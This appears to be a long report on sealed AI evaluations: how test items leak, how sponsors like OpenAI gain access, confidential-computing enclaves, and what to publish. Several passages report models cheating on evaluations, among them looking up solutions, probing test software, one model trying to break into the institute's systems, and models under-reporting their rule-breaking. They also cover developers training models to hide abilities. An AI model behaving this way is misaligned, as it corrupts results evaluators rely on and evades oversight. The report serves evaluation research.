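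Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against American export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods. The team also left some parts of a biological attack largely uncovered because they thought questions about them would be too risky.

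The biology forget set is less open than the questions. Researchers have to register to download it, because a large collection of texts on hazardous biology may be more useful to an attacker than a list of four-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues used the set first to decide what to filter out of their training data, and then to try to teach the filtered models the same knowledge.

Proxy questions make a test safer to publish but harder to interpret. According to Barnett and Thiergart, failure on a proxy is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task before it can do the dangerous one. Otherwise, a model could fail the proxy and still be dangerous. The similar results on the 122 private questions are evidence that WMDP measures more sensitive knowledge, but not that it measures whether someone could carry out an attack. An evaluator that tests the dangerous steps more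 directly can safely publish fewer items.

### Which economic results survive

Most of the economic models still work if the developer wants a low score, as long as the score falls only when the danger does. In Lazear's model, learning a topic corresponds to making the AI safe in one area. Announcing which areas will be tested still helps when the developer would otherwise decide that making the AI safe in every area was too expensive. In the game by Truong and colleagues, performance can be the share of harmful tasks that the AI fails, and drawing the test tasks at random still encourages the developer to work on every task it thinks might come up.

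The unlearning studies show that developers also have another option, which is to hide an ability instead of removing it. Suppose that removal costs V, hiding costs H, and failing the test costs K. If the evaluator announces the area and catches hidden abilities with probability q, the developer prefers removal when

V < H + qK

With V = 5, H = 1 and K = 10, q must be above 0.4. If the evaluator keeps the topics secret and tests this one with probability 0.6, q must be above about 0.67. Secrecy about the topic therefore gives the developer less reason to remove an ability, unless the evaluator becomes better at detecting hidden ones. Announcing the topic and varying the wording, answer format and attacks between tests may do more good.

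Leitner and Williams's warning that fear of failing leads to excessive caution also applies when the developer benefits from a low score. A developer that fears failing a biology test might use an unlearning method as destructive as RMU was on Llama-3-8B, and remove safe knowledge that doctors and researchers need. A clear description of what the evaluator considers dangerous would reduce the pressure to remove all related knowledge.

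The economic models assume that the test-taker will try, which fails when the developer prefers a low score. The evaluator then has to bring out the AI model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must be better at this than potential attackers, and suggest giving evaluators versions of the model without safety training and permission to train those versions further. Sealing the items does not replace this access, because a poorly equipped evaluator can get a misleadingly low score even on unseen questions.

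## Can a sealed test stay sealed?

To run a sealed test, an evaluator has to put the items into a model, and the model usually runs on the developer's computers. Before that, other people have written, checked and perhaps paid for the items. A sealed test can therefore leak in several ways:

- The developer can log the questions, because most outside evaluators test a model through its owner's interface.
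- Repeated tests reveal topics and formats. As in the repeated game by Truong and colleagues, a developer that has seen several rounds can guess what the next will cover, even if no item comes up twice.
- Writers and contractors see the items. Any of them could pass one on, or store it where a web crawler can find it.
- A sponsor may ask to see what it has paid for.
- Somebody may post a solution online, where the model can find it during the test.

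Developers often promise not to keep the questions outsiders use to test their models. In the Google DeepMind announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and "zero-logging" rules have long kept these questions confidential. The project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, warns that questions could still get into training data by accident. Neither document gives an example of a sealed test leaking through a developer's logs, but such a leak would be hard for outsiders to detect.

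An evaluator can't always hide a test among ordinary traffic either. The non-profit consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a private safety test with 24,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Sending thousands of these through an ordinary account would set off the developer's abuse detection. MLCommons therefore makes agreements with developers that authorise the prompts, according to its *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026). These agreements presumably also let the developer identify the test traffic.

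Contracted suppliers wrote the first AILuminate prompts. MLCommons now plans to add volunteers from its member organisations and authenticated members of the public, to get more varied prompts faster. More people will then have seen part of the test, and some of them may work for companies whose models are tested. MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt, which would help it trace a leak but not prevent one.

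### A sponsor with the answers

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, shows how a sponsor can get access to a sealed test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owns them and can read the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

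Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them didn't know. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most people believed that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. They thought the questions could leak only if a company searched its own logs for them, which seemed unlikely.

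OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It denied using the benchmark to guide the model's development, and it had a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed the result but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had cheated, though none of this is evidence that it did.

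A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large difference between a model's scores on the withheld problems and on the other 250. If the model's true success rate is 25%, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and 3 on the 250. The gap between the two scores would have to reach about 13 points, more than half the model's total score, to be twice the standard error of that gap. OpenAI also receives the statements of the 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

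The arrangement also affects comparisons between companies. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the FrontierMath problems, so the test is sealed for its competitors but not for OpenAI. On a dangerous capability evaluation, a sponsor with the same access could train its model to fail the items. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, which lets them decide whether to contribute but doesn't make the items more secret. To keep the items secret from the sponsor, the evaluator would have to own them and refuse to share them.

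### Answers found during the test

In a late 2025 report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, Hamin and Edelman described cheating by models. CAISI had used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cases where models had bypassed a task instead of solving it, and people checked every successful case the tool found. Some models had found answers online. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 security challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors had posted their solutions on the web. For SWE-bench Verified, models could look up later versions of the software that already contained the bug fix.

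Such successes were rare, at 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some. CAISI found four on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the newer and more capable models in the logs. Failed attempts to get round the tasks were much more common.

The effect may be larger when a model's main tool is a search engine. CAISI's *Background* cites Scale AI, a company that caught models looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. CAISI doesn't say whether the 15% drop was measured on all the questions or only on those whose answers the models had found.

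CAISI calls the problem solution contamination. The model can look up a published solution during the test, so unlike contamination in training data, this can happen even if the test is newer than the model. Making the developer hand in a frozen model doesn't help, and neither does drawing the items at random from a published pool, because the model can look up whichever items it gets. Checking whether a model can recite the test from memory won't reveal the problem.

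If the evaluator writes its own items and nobody has published the answers, the model cannot find them online. But a model that searches anyway may send part of the question to a search engine or another website, which creates a new leak.

The obvious remedy is to disconnect the model from the internet. CAISI is moving its coding tests fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In its security tests, models may still install software packages and visit approved websites, because some uses, such as reading documentation, are legitimate. Real attackers can use the whole web, so an offline test could make a model look less dangerous than it is. CAISI also suggests that test developers share written solutions only on request. Even an offline test can contain its own answers. In CAISI's tests, models found a Cybench solution that someone had accidentally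 left in a configuration file.

Britain's AI Security Institute published a similar analysis of its own security tests, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. It reports that every model checked had sometimes tried to break the rules. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

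These figures count attempts to cheat, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. The institute's staff read the transcripts behind its published results, and as far as they know, no model got away with cheating in those results. More capable models didn't try to cheat more often. But when the institute asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the rule-breaking. An evaluator therefore has to examine what a model did, which takes time and delays the results.

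One case shows how a model could itself expose a sealed test. The institute had accidentally set up an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the institute's testing systems from a service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert, and no information leaked. An evaluator that keeps answers or future items on the systems that run the test has to protect them from the model as well as from the developer.

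### Neither side will hand over its secrets

An evaluator can keep its questions out of a developer's logs by running the model on its own computers. This is easy with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With a proprietary model, the developer would have to hand over the weights, which cost a great deal to train and could be dangerous if stolen. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of a developer giving an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a test.

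The developer won't hand over the model, and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the items. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out that one side has always had to take the risk. That has usually been the evaluator, because the developer can refuse to release its weights.

More evaluators will face this problem as governments require outside audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, starting in 2028, Illinois will require developers with leading models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits.

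Confidential computing offers a neutral place to run the test, called a secure enclave. This is a computer, or part of one, whose chip encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using secret numbers the manufacturer built into it, and anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely what the enclave will do with a file before sending it.

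An enclave usually protects one customer from the company that owns the computer. An enclave used for a test must also protect two customers from each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the two balances, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then sends in a balance.

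An AI test is harder to keep sealed because the developer doesn't want to reveal the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal the code that scores the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, lets either side hide parts of its code. A checking program then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator therefore knows that the developer's hidden code can't send the test questions to the developer.

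With OpenMined's software, PySyft, a test proceeds as follows:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions to practise with.
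5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code, blacking out what it wants to hide.
6. Each side reviews the visible part of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test once both have approved, and sends the results to whichever side they chose beforehand.

### The first test with real secrets

OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, but the rehearsal used no confidential material. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset.

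In a Google DeepMind project that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026, two evaluators tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google couldn't see their prompts, and they couldn't see the model's weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. These covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

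AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't give the number of prompts AVERI used. The technical report therefore shows that two organisations could complete the procedure with assets they wanted to protect, but it provides no evidence about the model's safety or whether earlier tests had leaked.

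The pilot was also easier to run than many dangerous capability evaluations would be. Flash Lite was the cheapest model in its family, and it ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The AILuminate prompts are meant to elicit harmful answers, whereas an agent might work on a security task for hours and need other software. But an enclave that lets nothing out also stops an agent from looking up answers online.

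The technical report puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from measurements by NVIDIA, the maker of the graphics chip, and not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle.

### What AVERI still had to trust

In the general design, the owner of the computer could read the secrets only with the chip manufacturer's help. In this pilot, Google owned the model under test and the cloud computer that ran it, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than it would have under the general design. Renting the enclave from one of Google's competitors would have reduced that dependence.

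AVERI couldn't check all the code either. Gemini relied on some of Google's own closed-source functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap, which weakens the assurance that no code could send out the prompts. The enclave's operating system had a similar gap. Its source code is open, but building it requires private keys, so outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to compare with the one that ran.

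Both sides also had to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips. Outsiders cannot inspect the lowest layers of an Intel processor's software, and if the secret numbers in the chips leaked, an attestation would prove nothing.

Even a perfect enclave wouldn't show that the developer had uploaded the model its customers use, or that the model was performing as well as it could. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes looking for hidden abilities by using confidential computing, which would let evaluators measure a model's internal activity without seeing its weights. The proposal would also limit what information could leave the enclave.

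An enclave also does little to prevent domain-level gaming. Google knows the broad subjects AILuminate covers and received a report on the results, so it could train for those subjects without seeing a prompt.

AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other developers. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that AI companies could pay into a common fund for audits, or that a company could pay for its audit without choosing the auditor. A common fund would also give an evaluator less reason to sell ownership of a test to a single company, as Epoch AI did.

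### How long a sealed test lasts

Nobody has measured how often sealed tests leak, so any estimate must start from a guess. Suppose that each time an evaluator runs a test through a developer's interface, there is a 2% chance that the items later get into that developer's training data. An evaluator that tests five developers four times a year makes 20 runs. A fixed test then has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of lasting the year without a leak, and the first leak comes after two and a half years on average. If the chance is 10% per run, the average falls to six months.

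The records of real tests give a more direct estimate, although they show when evaluators replaced a test, not when it leaked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the main set of problems to February 2025 and the hardest to July 2025. Epoch AI replaced both in June 2026, after about 15 and 11 months, because it found errors in 42% of the problems. METR updated its suite in January 2026 and again in November, after the strongest models had become too capable for it.

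These cases suggest that an evaluator should expect to replace a sealed test about once a year. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two organisations and neither replaced its test because of a known leak. But it suggests that errors and rapid progress in AI can stop a test from being useful even if its items stay secret.

MLCommons cites a broader assessment called BenchRisk, which scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against failures. The median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. The scores are expert judgements of each benchmark's documented precautions, so they don't show how many months a benchmark will last. MLCommons expects even AILuminate to deteriorate. It plans to retire prompts when measurements show a problem, for example when a prompt no longer separates safer models from less safe ones, rather than replace them on fixed dates.

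The cost of replacement depends mainly on the type of item. Li and colleagues' questions about hazardous knowledge cost about $50 each, so replacing 1,000 similar questions a year would cost around $50,000. FrontierMath's contributors reportedly received $300 to $1,000. If that was the fee for each problem, 300 new ones would cost $90,000 to $300,000, not including the cost of checking them for errors.

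Long agent tasks take the most work to replace. Timing three successful attempts at a replacement for each of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January suite would take almost 750 hours of skilled work, even if each attempt took only eight hours.

An evaluator could write several years' worth of items at once and keep most of them in reserve, as MLCommons does on a smaller scale. If some items leaked, the evaluator could replace them immediately. But AI may improve so much that the reserve items are too easy by the time the evaluator needs them.

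## Which parts of a test can be published, and when?

An evaluator that replaces its sealed items about once a year soon has a stock of old ones it could publish. It could release other parts of the test much earlier, such as a description of the domain or the scoring rule. Researchers and official bodies have suggested several ways to combine secrecy with disclosure, which differ in which parts the evaluator releases and whether it releases them before or after testing.

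### Content and design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (the group behind *Strategic Evaluation*) propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the correct answers, the rule for matching a model's output to those answers, and the method of combining the results into one score. The design is a statement of what the test should measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

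In the invented security test, the content is the 600 programs, their hidden words and the rule of one point per word. The design is the claim that the test measures skill at finding security mistakes in ordinary web programs. The evidence might be a study showing that higher-scoring models also find more mistakes in real companies' programs.

Such evidence is harder to get for dangerous capabilities. The College Board can check whether SAT scores predict college grades, but nobody can let people attempt a biological attack to see whether a test predicted their success. Britain's AI Security Institute wants its automated tests to correlate with the results of red-teaming and human uplift studies, and an evaluator could publish that correlation without revealing any items. It couldn't publish the whole design, though, because a detailed account of how an AI model might contribute to an attack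 often requires highly sensitive information, according to the institute.

Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about the scoring rule. They define it as part of the content and would hide even the scoring thresholds, but their conclusion lists scoring methods among the things to publish. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has good reason to announce the threshold, since Gekker and colleagues advise all parties to agree on it before testing. The evaluator can still hide some details of the scoring. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, suggests adding checks that the model doesn't know about, such as extra tests to catch a model that wrote the expected output into its program instead of computing it.

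### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five tests:

- The SAT.
- The Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- SEAL, a set of private leaderboards from the data company Scale AI.
- Chatbot Arena.
- HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks.

| Test | Items | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret before the exam | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | People have to write new items constantly |
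| NIST face recognition | Secret, often even after the test | Protocols, error measures and detailed reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| SEAL | Secret | Broad categories and general method | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | New questions from users each time | Ranking method, votes and logs | Companies can submit many versions and publish the best |
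| HELM | Public | 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measure, all documented | Developers can train on the items |

None of the five fits the proposal exactly. Truong and colleagues present the SAT as a model of private content, but New York law requires the College Board to publish several versions of the test after they are used. HELM, the most open of the five, withholds some medical items to protect patients.

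The case of NIST suggests that an organisation can earn trust by means other than publishing its test design. Truong and colleagues rate NIST's disclosure of the design as moderate but trust in the organisation as high. They attribute SEAL's lower trust rating to Scale AI's commercial stake in the results, which NIST does not have. People may therefore trust a sealed test mainly because of who runs it. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of neutrality from that of disclosure.

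NIST also has a practical advantage over most evaluators of language models. Companies submit their face recognition algorithms to NIST, so it doesn't have to send its secret photographs to the companies.

### A sealed exam with full release afterwards

The "LLM Olympiad" that Cruz and Aji propose keeps its tasks secret only until the exam is over. It would work like this:

1. The organisers publish a syllabus. This sets the format of questions and answers, the limits on time and tools, the scoring policy and what they will release afterwards. One sample syllabus allows 12,000 characters of input, 1,000 of output and 30 seconds per item. It doesn't say what kinds of task to expect.
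2. They invite the public to propose tasks, each with a plan for scoring it and an account of where its data came from. In the simplest version, people who contribute tasks may not enter models in the same round.
3. A small committee chooses a varied set, looks for overlaps with existing text and tries to find ambiguities and scoring loopholes.
4. The committee locks the tasks in an encrypted archive and publishes a hash of it.
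5. Developers commit to a frozen model before they see any tasks.
6. The organisers run every model with the same software and settings. If they discover a scoring error, they announce it, correct it and run all the models again.
7. They publish the results, and then the tasks, the scoring code and the testing software.

Freezing the model before the test and publishing the questions soon afterward makes leaks through a developer's logs much less harmful. A developer that records the questions during the test learns them only a little earlier than everyone else, and its frozen model can't benefit from them.

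Cruz and Aji acknowledge that nobody has run a pilot. They also acknowledge that if a developer won't hand over its weights, the organisers can't rule out that its interface passes questions to a different system, even if the developer promises to keep the model unchanged. The organisers could repeat a few questions to see whether the answers change, and they would report results from such models separately as less certain. The most capable models are often proprietary, so the results would be least certain for many of the models that matter most.

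The exam would also contain only a few kinds of task. If a model's scores on different kinds of task have a standard deviation of 0.25, its average over eight kinds has a standard error of about 0.09, so the ranking could easily depend on which kinds the committee happened to choose.

For dangerous capabilities, the main weakness is the full release. It uses up every task, so each exam needs a new set, which is very expensive when a task takes a skilled person a day. Some tasks could also help attackers, so Cruz and Aji suggest delaying or partly redacting security-sensitive material, but then outsiders can't fully check the results. Cruz and Aji also hope for at least one exam a year, but a developer that wants to release a model in March won't wait until October to find out whether it is dangerous.

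### A published test with an alarm

*CapBencher* describes how to publish all of a test's questions without fully revealing the answers. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, an earlier presentation of the method by Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, points out that it takes a lot of work to keep replacing tests. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the FrontierMath benchmark, and more than 1,000 experts worked on another, Humanity's Last Exam.

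Their example is the question "What is 3 times 6?" The evaluator changes it in three steps:

1. It adds an instruction to add 1 to the result or subtract 1 from it, at random. Both 17 and 19 are now correct.
2. It picks one of them at random, say 19, and publishes that as the answer.
3. It does the same for every question and scores models against the published answers.

A model that is perfect at arithmetic will match the published answer only about half the time, so one that scores well above 50% has probably seen the answers. In the invented security test, the evaluator could hide two words in each program, tell the model to submit either one at random, and publish only one of them as correct.

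Ishida and colleagues found that the altered tests ranked models in nearly the same order as the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The alarm also worked when they trained models on translations of the test, especially into similar languages. Offering four valid answers instead of two lowers the ceiling to 25%. The alarm then tends to go off after less training on the answers, but differences in ability become harder to track.

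The alarm is much less sensitive for weak models. Suppose a test has 400 questions with two valid answers each. A model that can solve a share t of the questions, and has memorised a share m of the published answers, can expect to score about

m + (1 − m)t/2

Even a perfect model that has memorised nothing will exceed 54% only about one time in 20, so the evaluator might treat any score above that as a sign of memorisation. A model with t = 0.95 and m = 0.3 would score about 63% and be flagged, but a model with t = 0.4 and the same m would score 44% and go undetected. Because the evaluator has to double a model's score to estimate its real ability, it would conclude that this second model can solve 88% of the questions. Undetected memorisation can therefore inflate results more under this method than on an ordinary published test, where the same model would score 58%.

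A determined developer can also avoid the alarm by working out both valid answers to each question and training its model to give either one, which would raise the score to about 50% but no higher. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation can train its model to fail the published questions, which moves the score further from the level that triggers the alarm. This and the risk of publishing hazardous questions are the method's main weaknesses for such tests.

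### A practice set and a test set

Before evaluators measure what a model can do, they usually try different prompts, settings and supporting software to bring out its abilities. If they do this on the same items they later use for the reported results, they may choose a prompt that happens to suit those items. The AI Security Institute warns that this can overestimate the model's abilities, and it uses separate tasks for choosing the setup and for measuring the model.

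The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detailed advice. The network's members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which the evaluators use to see how the model behaves.
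2. A tuning set of 70% to 80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set of 20% to 30%, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning and which provides the reported score.

The network calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because a very large collection needs a smaller share for tuning.

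An evaluator could publish the tuning set and seal the evaluation set. Developers would then see what the test looks like, and outsiders could look for faulty items. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets would also help reveal item-level gaming, provided the items were divided at random. Items from the same template would have to go into the same set, or a developer could learn the sealed items' patterns from the published ones.

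The main weakness is that the final test becomes small. Of 600 programs, 120 to 180 would remain for the evaluation set, and the standard error for a model that solves half of them would be about 0.04 instead of 0.02. Of METR's 31 longest tasks, only six to nine would remain, with a standard error of 0.17 to 0.20.

Publishing the whole tuning set would also be a mistake if the developer wants a low score, because it could train its model to fail those items. The model would then fail with every prompt the evaluators tried, and they couldn't tell which prompt works best on the sealed items. They need at least some tuning items that the developer has never seen.

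### What official bodies do

In the 2024 statement defending its confidential methods, Britain's AI Safety Institute said it planned to publish only a selection of its results. It has since become more open about its tools and procedures. It released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which comes with many public benchmarks, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

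The AI Security Institute has also explained that, before it receives a model, its staff write and approve the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report. Research directors and outside advisers review this work. The institute compares the process to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a plan before collecting data. It still wants to avoid revealing its full methodology to companies, and it asks them to guarantee that they won't log its questions. This is fairly close to publishing a test's design and sealing its content. If the institute also published a hash of each approved plan, outsiders could later check that it had followed the plan.

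In the United States, CAISI also recommends sharing the full records of a model's attempts on a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. It cites SWE-bench, whose public records let outsiders work out how much a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators that can't share records can still describe their settings and how they looked for cheating. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models.

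In July 2026 NIST began AITE, a testing programme that hides its test data from developers to avoid contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises that keeping questions, answers or both private reduces contamination. It also advises evaluators to inspect a test's items by hand where possible before using it. An evaluator using someone else's sealed test can't inspect the items unless the owner gives it access.

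The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for this kind of access to developers' own tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, companies that sign it agree to give independent outside evaluators their test sets and past results. They also agree not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs.

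Under the code, a developer can withhold a test from the public, as Anthropic does with its 33-question biology test, but must show its test sets to independent evaluators. Those evaluators can keep their own questions from the developer. This arrangement protects the questions better than publication would and gives at least one outsider a chance to find mistakes. However, the ban on storing questions is hard to enforce without technical protection such as a secure enclave.

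According to the network's guidance, the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. The public can't repeat a sealed test, but a second evaluator with access to the items could.

### The case against sealing

Some critics would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new items. Truong and colleagues summarise the critics' view that hiding anything makes bias more likely and favours people with special access. OpenAI tried an open approach in 2023 with its Evals project, inviting anyone to contribute public tests and giving those who wrote good ones access to GPT-4. The critics have three strong objections to sealed tests, and evaluators can partly answer each.

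Faulty items can go unnoticed when few people can read them, as the errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems did. An outside audit could have found these errors quickly, since a random sample of ten problems would have had a 99.6% chance of including a faulty one. If auditors check 50 random items and find no faults, the evaluator can be fairly confident that less than about 6% of the whole set is faulty. It can then retire those 50 and publish them, so that anyone can check the auditors' work.

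But the auditors have to be able to recognise faults. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each problem in its review of SWE-bench Verified, which is a lot of work even for a sample. A sample also shows roughly how many items are faulty, but not which of the unsampled items are. Every additional auditor could also leak the items. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) published a commitment that lets a third party audit their withheld items without seeing them. A commitment can show that nobody has changed the items, but somebody still has to read an item to discover that its answer is wrong.

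An evaluator may also have something to gain from the result. Truong and colleagues worry that a company that sells access to its tests, or advises the developers it tests, could shape those tests to favour its clients. Scale AI's clients could benefit even without dishonesty if the training data they buy resemble the tasks in SEAL. One remedy, proposed by Cruz and Aji, is to have separate groups set the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. Publishing retired items would also let outsiders look for signs of favouritism.

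But the developer may have released its model months before then. The bias may also lie in the choice of topics, even if each item looks fair by itself. Auditors whom the evaluator picks and pays may be reluctant to criticise it. Government evaluators don't sell anything to developers, but the British institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release, so it has some reason to avoid offending them.

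The third objection is that a developer can't contest a result it can't examine. Suppose a model in the invented security test solves 42 of the 60 programs, above the threshold of 40. The developer may believe some programs were faulty but has no way to show it. The evaluator could retire the disputed programs and hand them over, or ask an independent expert to review them. Cruz and Aji suggest a simple appeals process and would rerun every model after any correction.

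Appeals can make the scores less accurate if only the developer chooses what to dispute. Suppose three faulty programs gave the model points it hadn't earned, and three others rejected correct answers. The errors cancel out, so 42 is the right score. A developer that wants a low score will dispute only the first three, and the score will fall to 39, just below the threshold. Barr expected the same one-sided objections from banks. An independent reviewer should therefore check a random selection of passes and failures. Even a fair review takes time, and the evaluator can't reuse any disputed item that the developer sees. For hazardous biology items, the evaluator may never be able to show the developer's whole team what the model got right.

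Hiding what a test covers also creates problems. Truong and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Ghalme and colleagues that hiding a decision rule can make decisions less accurate when its designer doesn't know what people think the rule is. They also cite Bechavod and colleagues, who studied people working together to infer a hidden rule. Several developers could likewise pool their results to work out what a fixed sealed test covers, leaving others at a disadvantage. Publishing the domain would reduce that disadvantage, and the evaluator could still keep its items secret.

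### What to publish for a dangerous capability evaluation

Whether to publish each part of a test depends on how much developers and outside researchers could learn from it, and on how easily a developer or an attacker could misuse it. Timing also matters, because an item that would ruin a test if published while still in use may do little harm once the evaluator has stopped using it.

| Part of the test | Gain from publishing it | Risk | Best time |
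|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Developers learn which dangers to work on, and readers can tell what a score means | Developers neglect dangers outside it, and very detailed descriptions could help attackers | Before testing, without the most sensitive details |
| Example items | Everyone can see the format and difficulty | Developers train for the format, or train the model to fail it | Before testing, using harmless items that don't count towards the score |
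| Live items | Outsiders can find faults and repeat the test | Developers train models to pass or fail them, and hazardous items could teach attackers | Never while in use; auditors can read a sample |
| Answers | Outsiders can find wrong answers and check the scoring | Training on the items becomes easier, and an answer may be more hazardous than its question | With retired items, if the answers are harmless |
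| Scoring rule | Outsiders can find loopholes, and developers know the threshold in advance | Developers and models look for easy points | General rule and threshold before testing; detailed checks once they are out of use |
| Retired items | Outsiders can check old results, and developers can contest them | Developers learn patterns that live items share, and hazardous items remain hazardous | After the results, once the evaluator has removed close copies from the live test |
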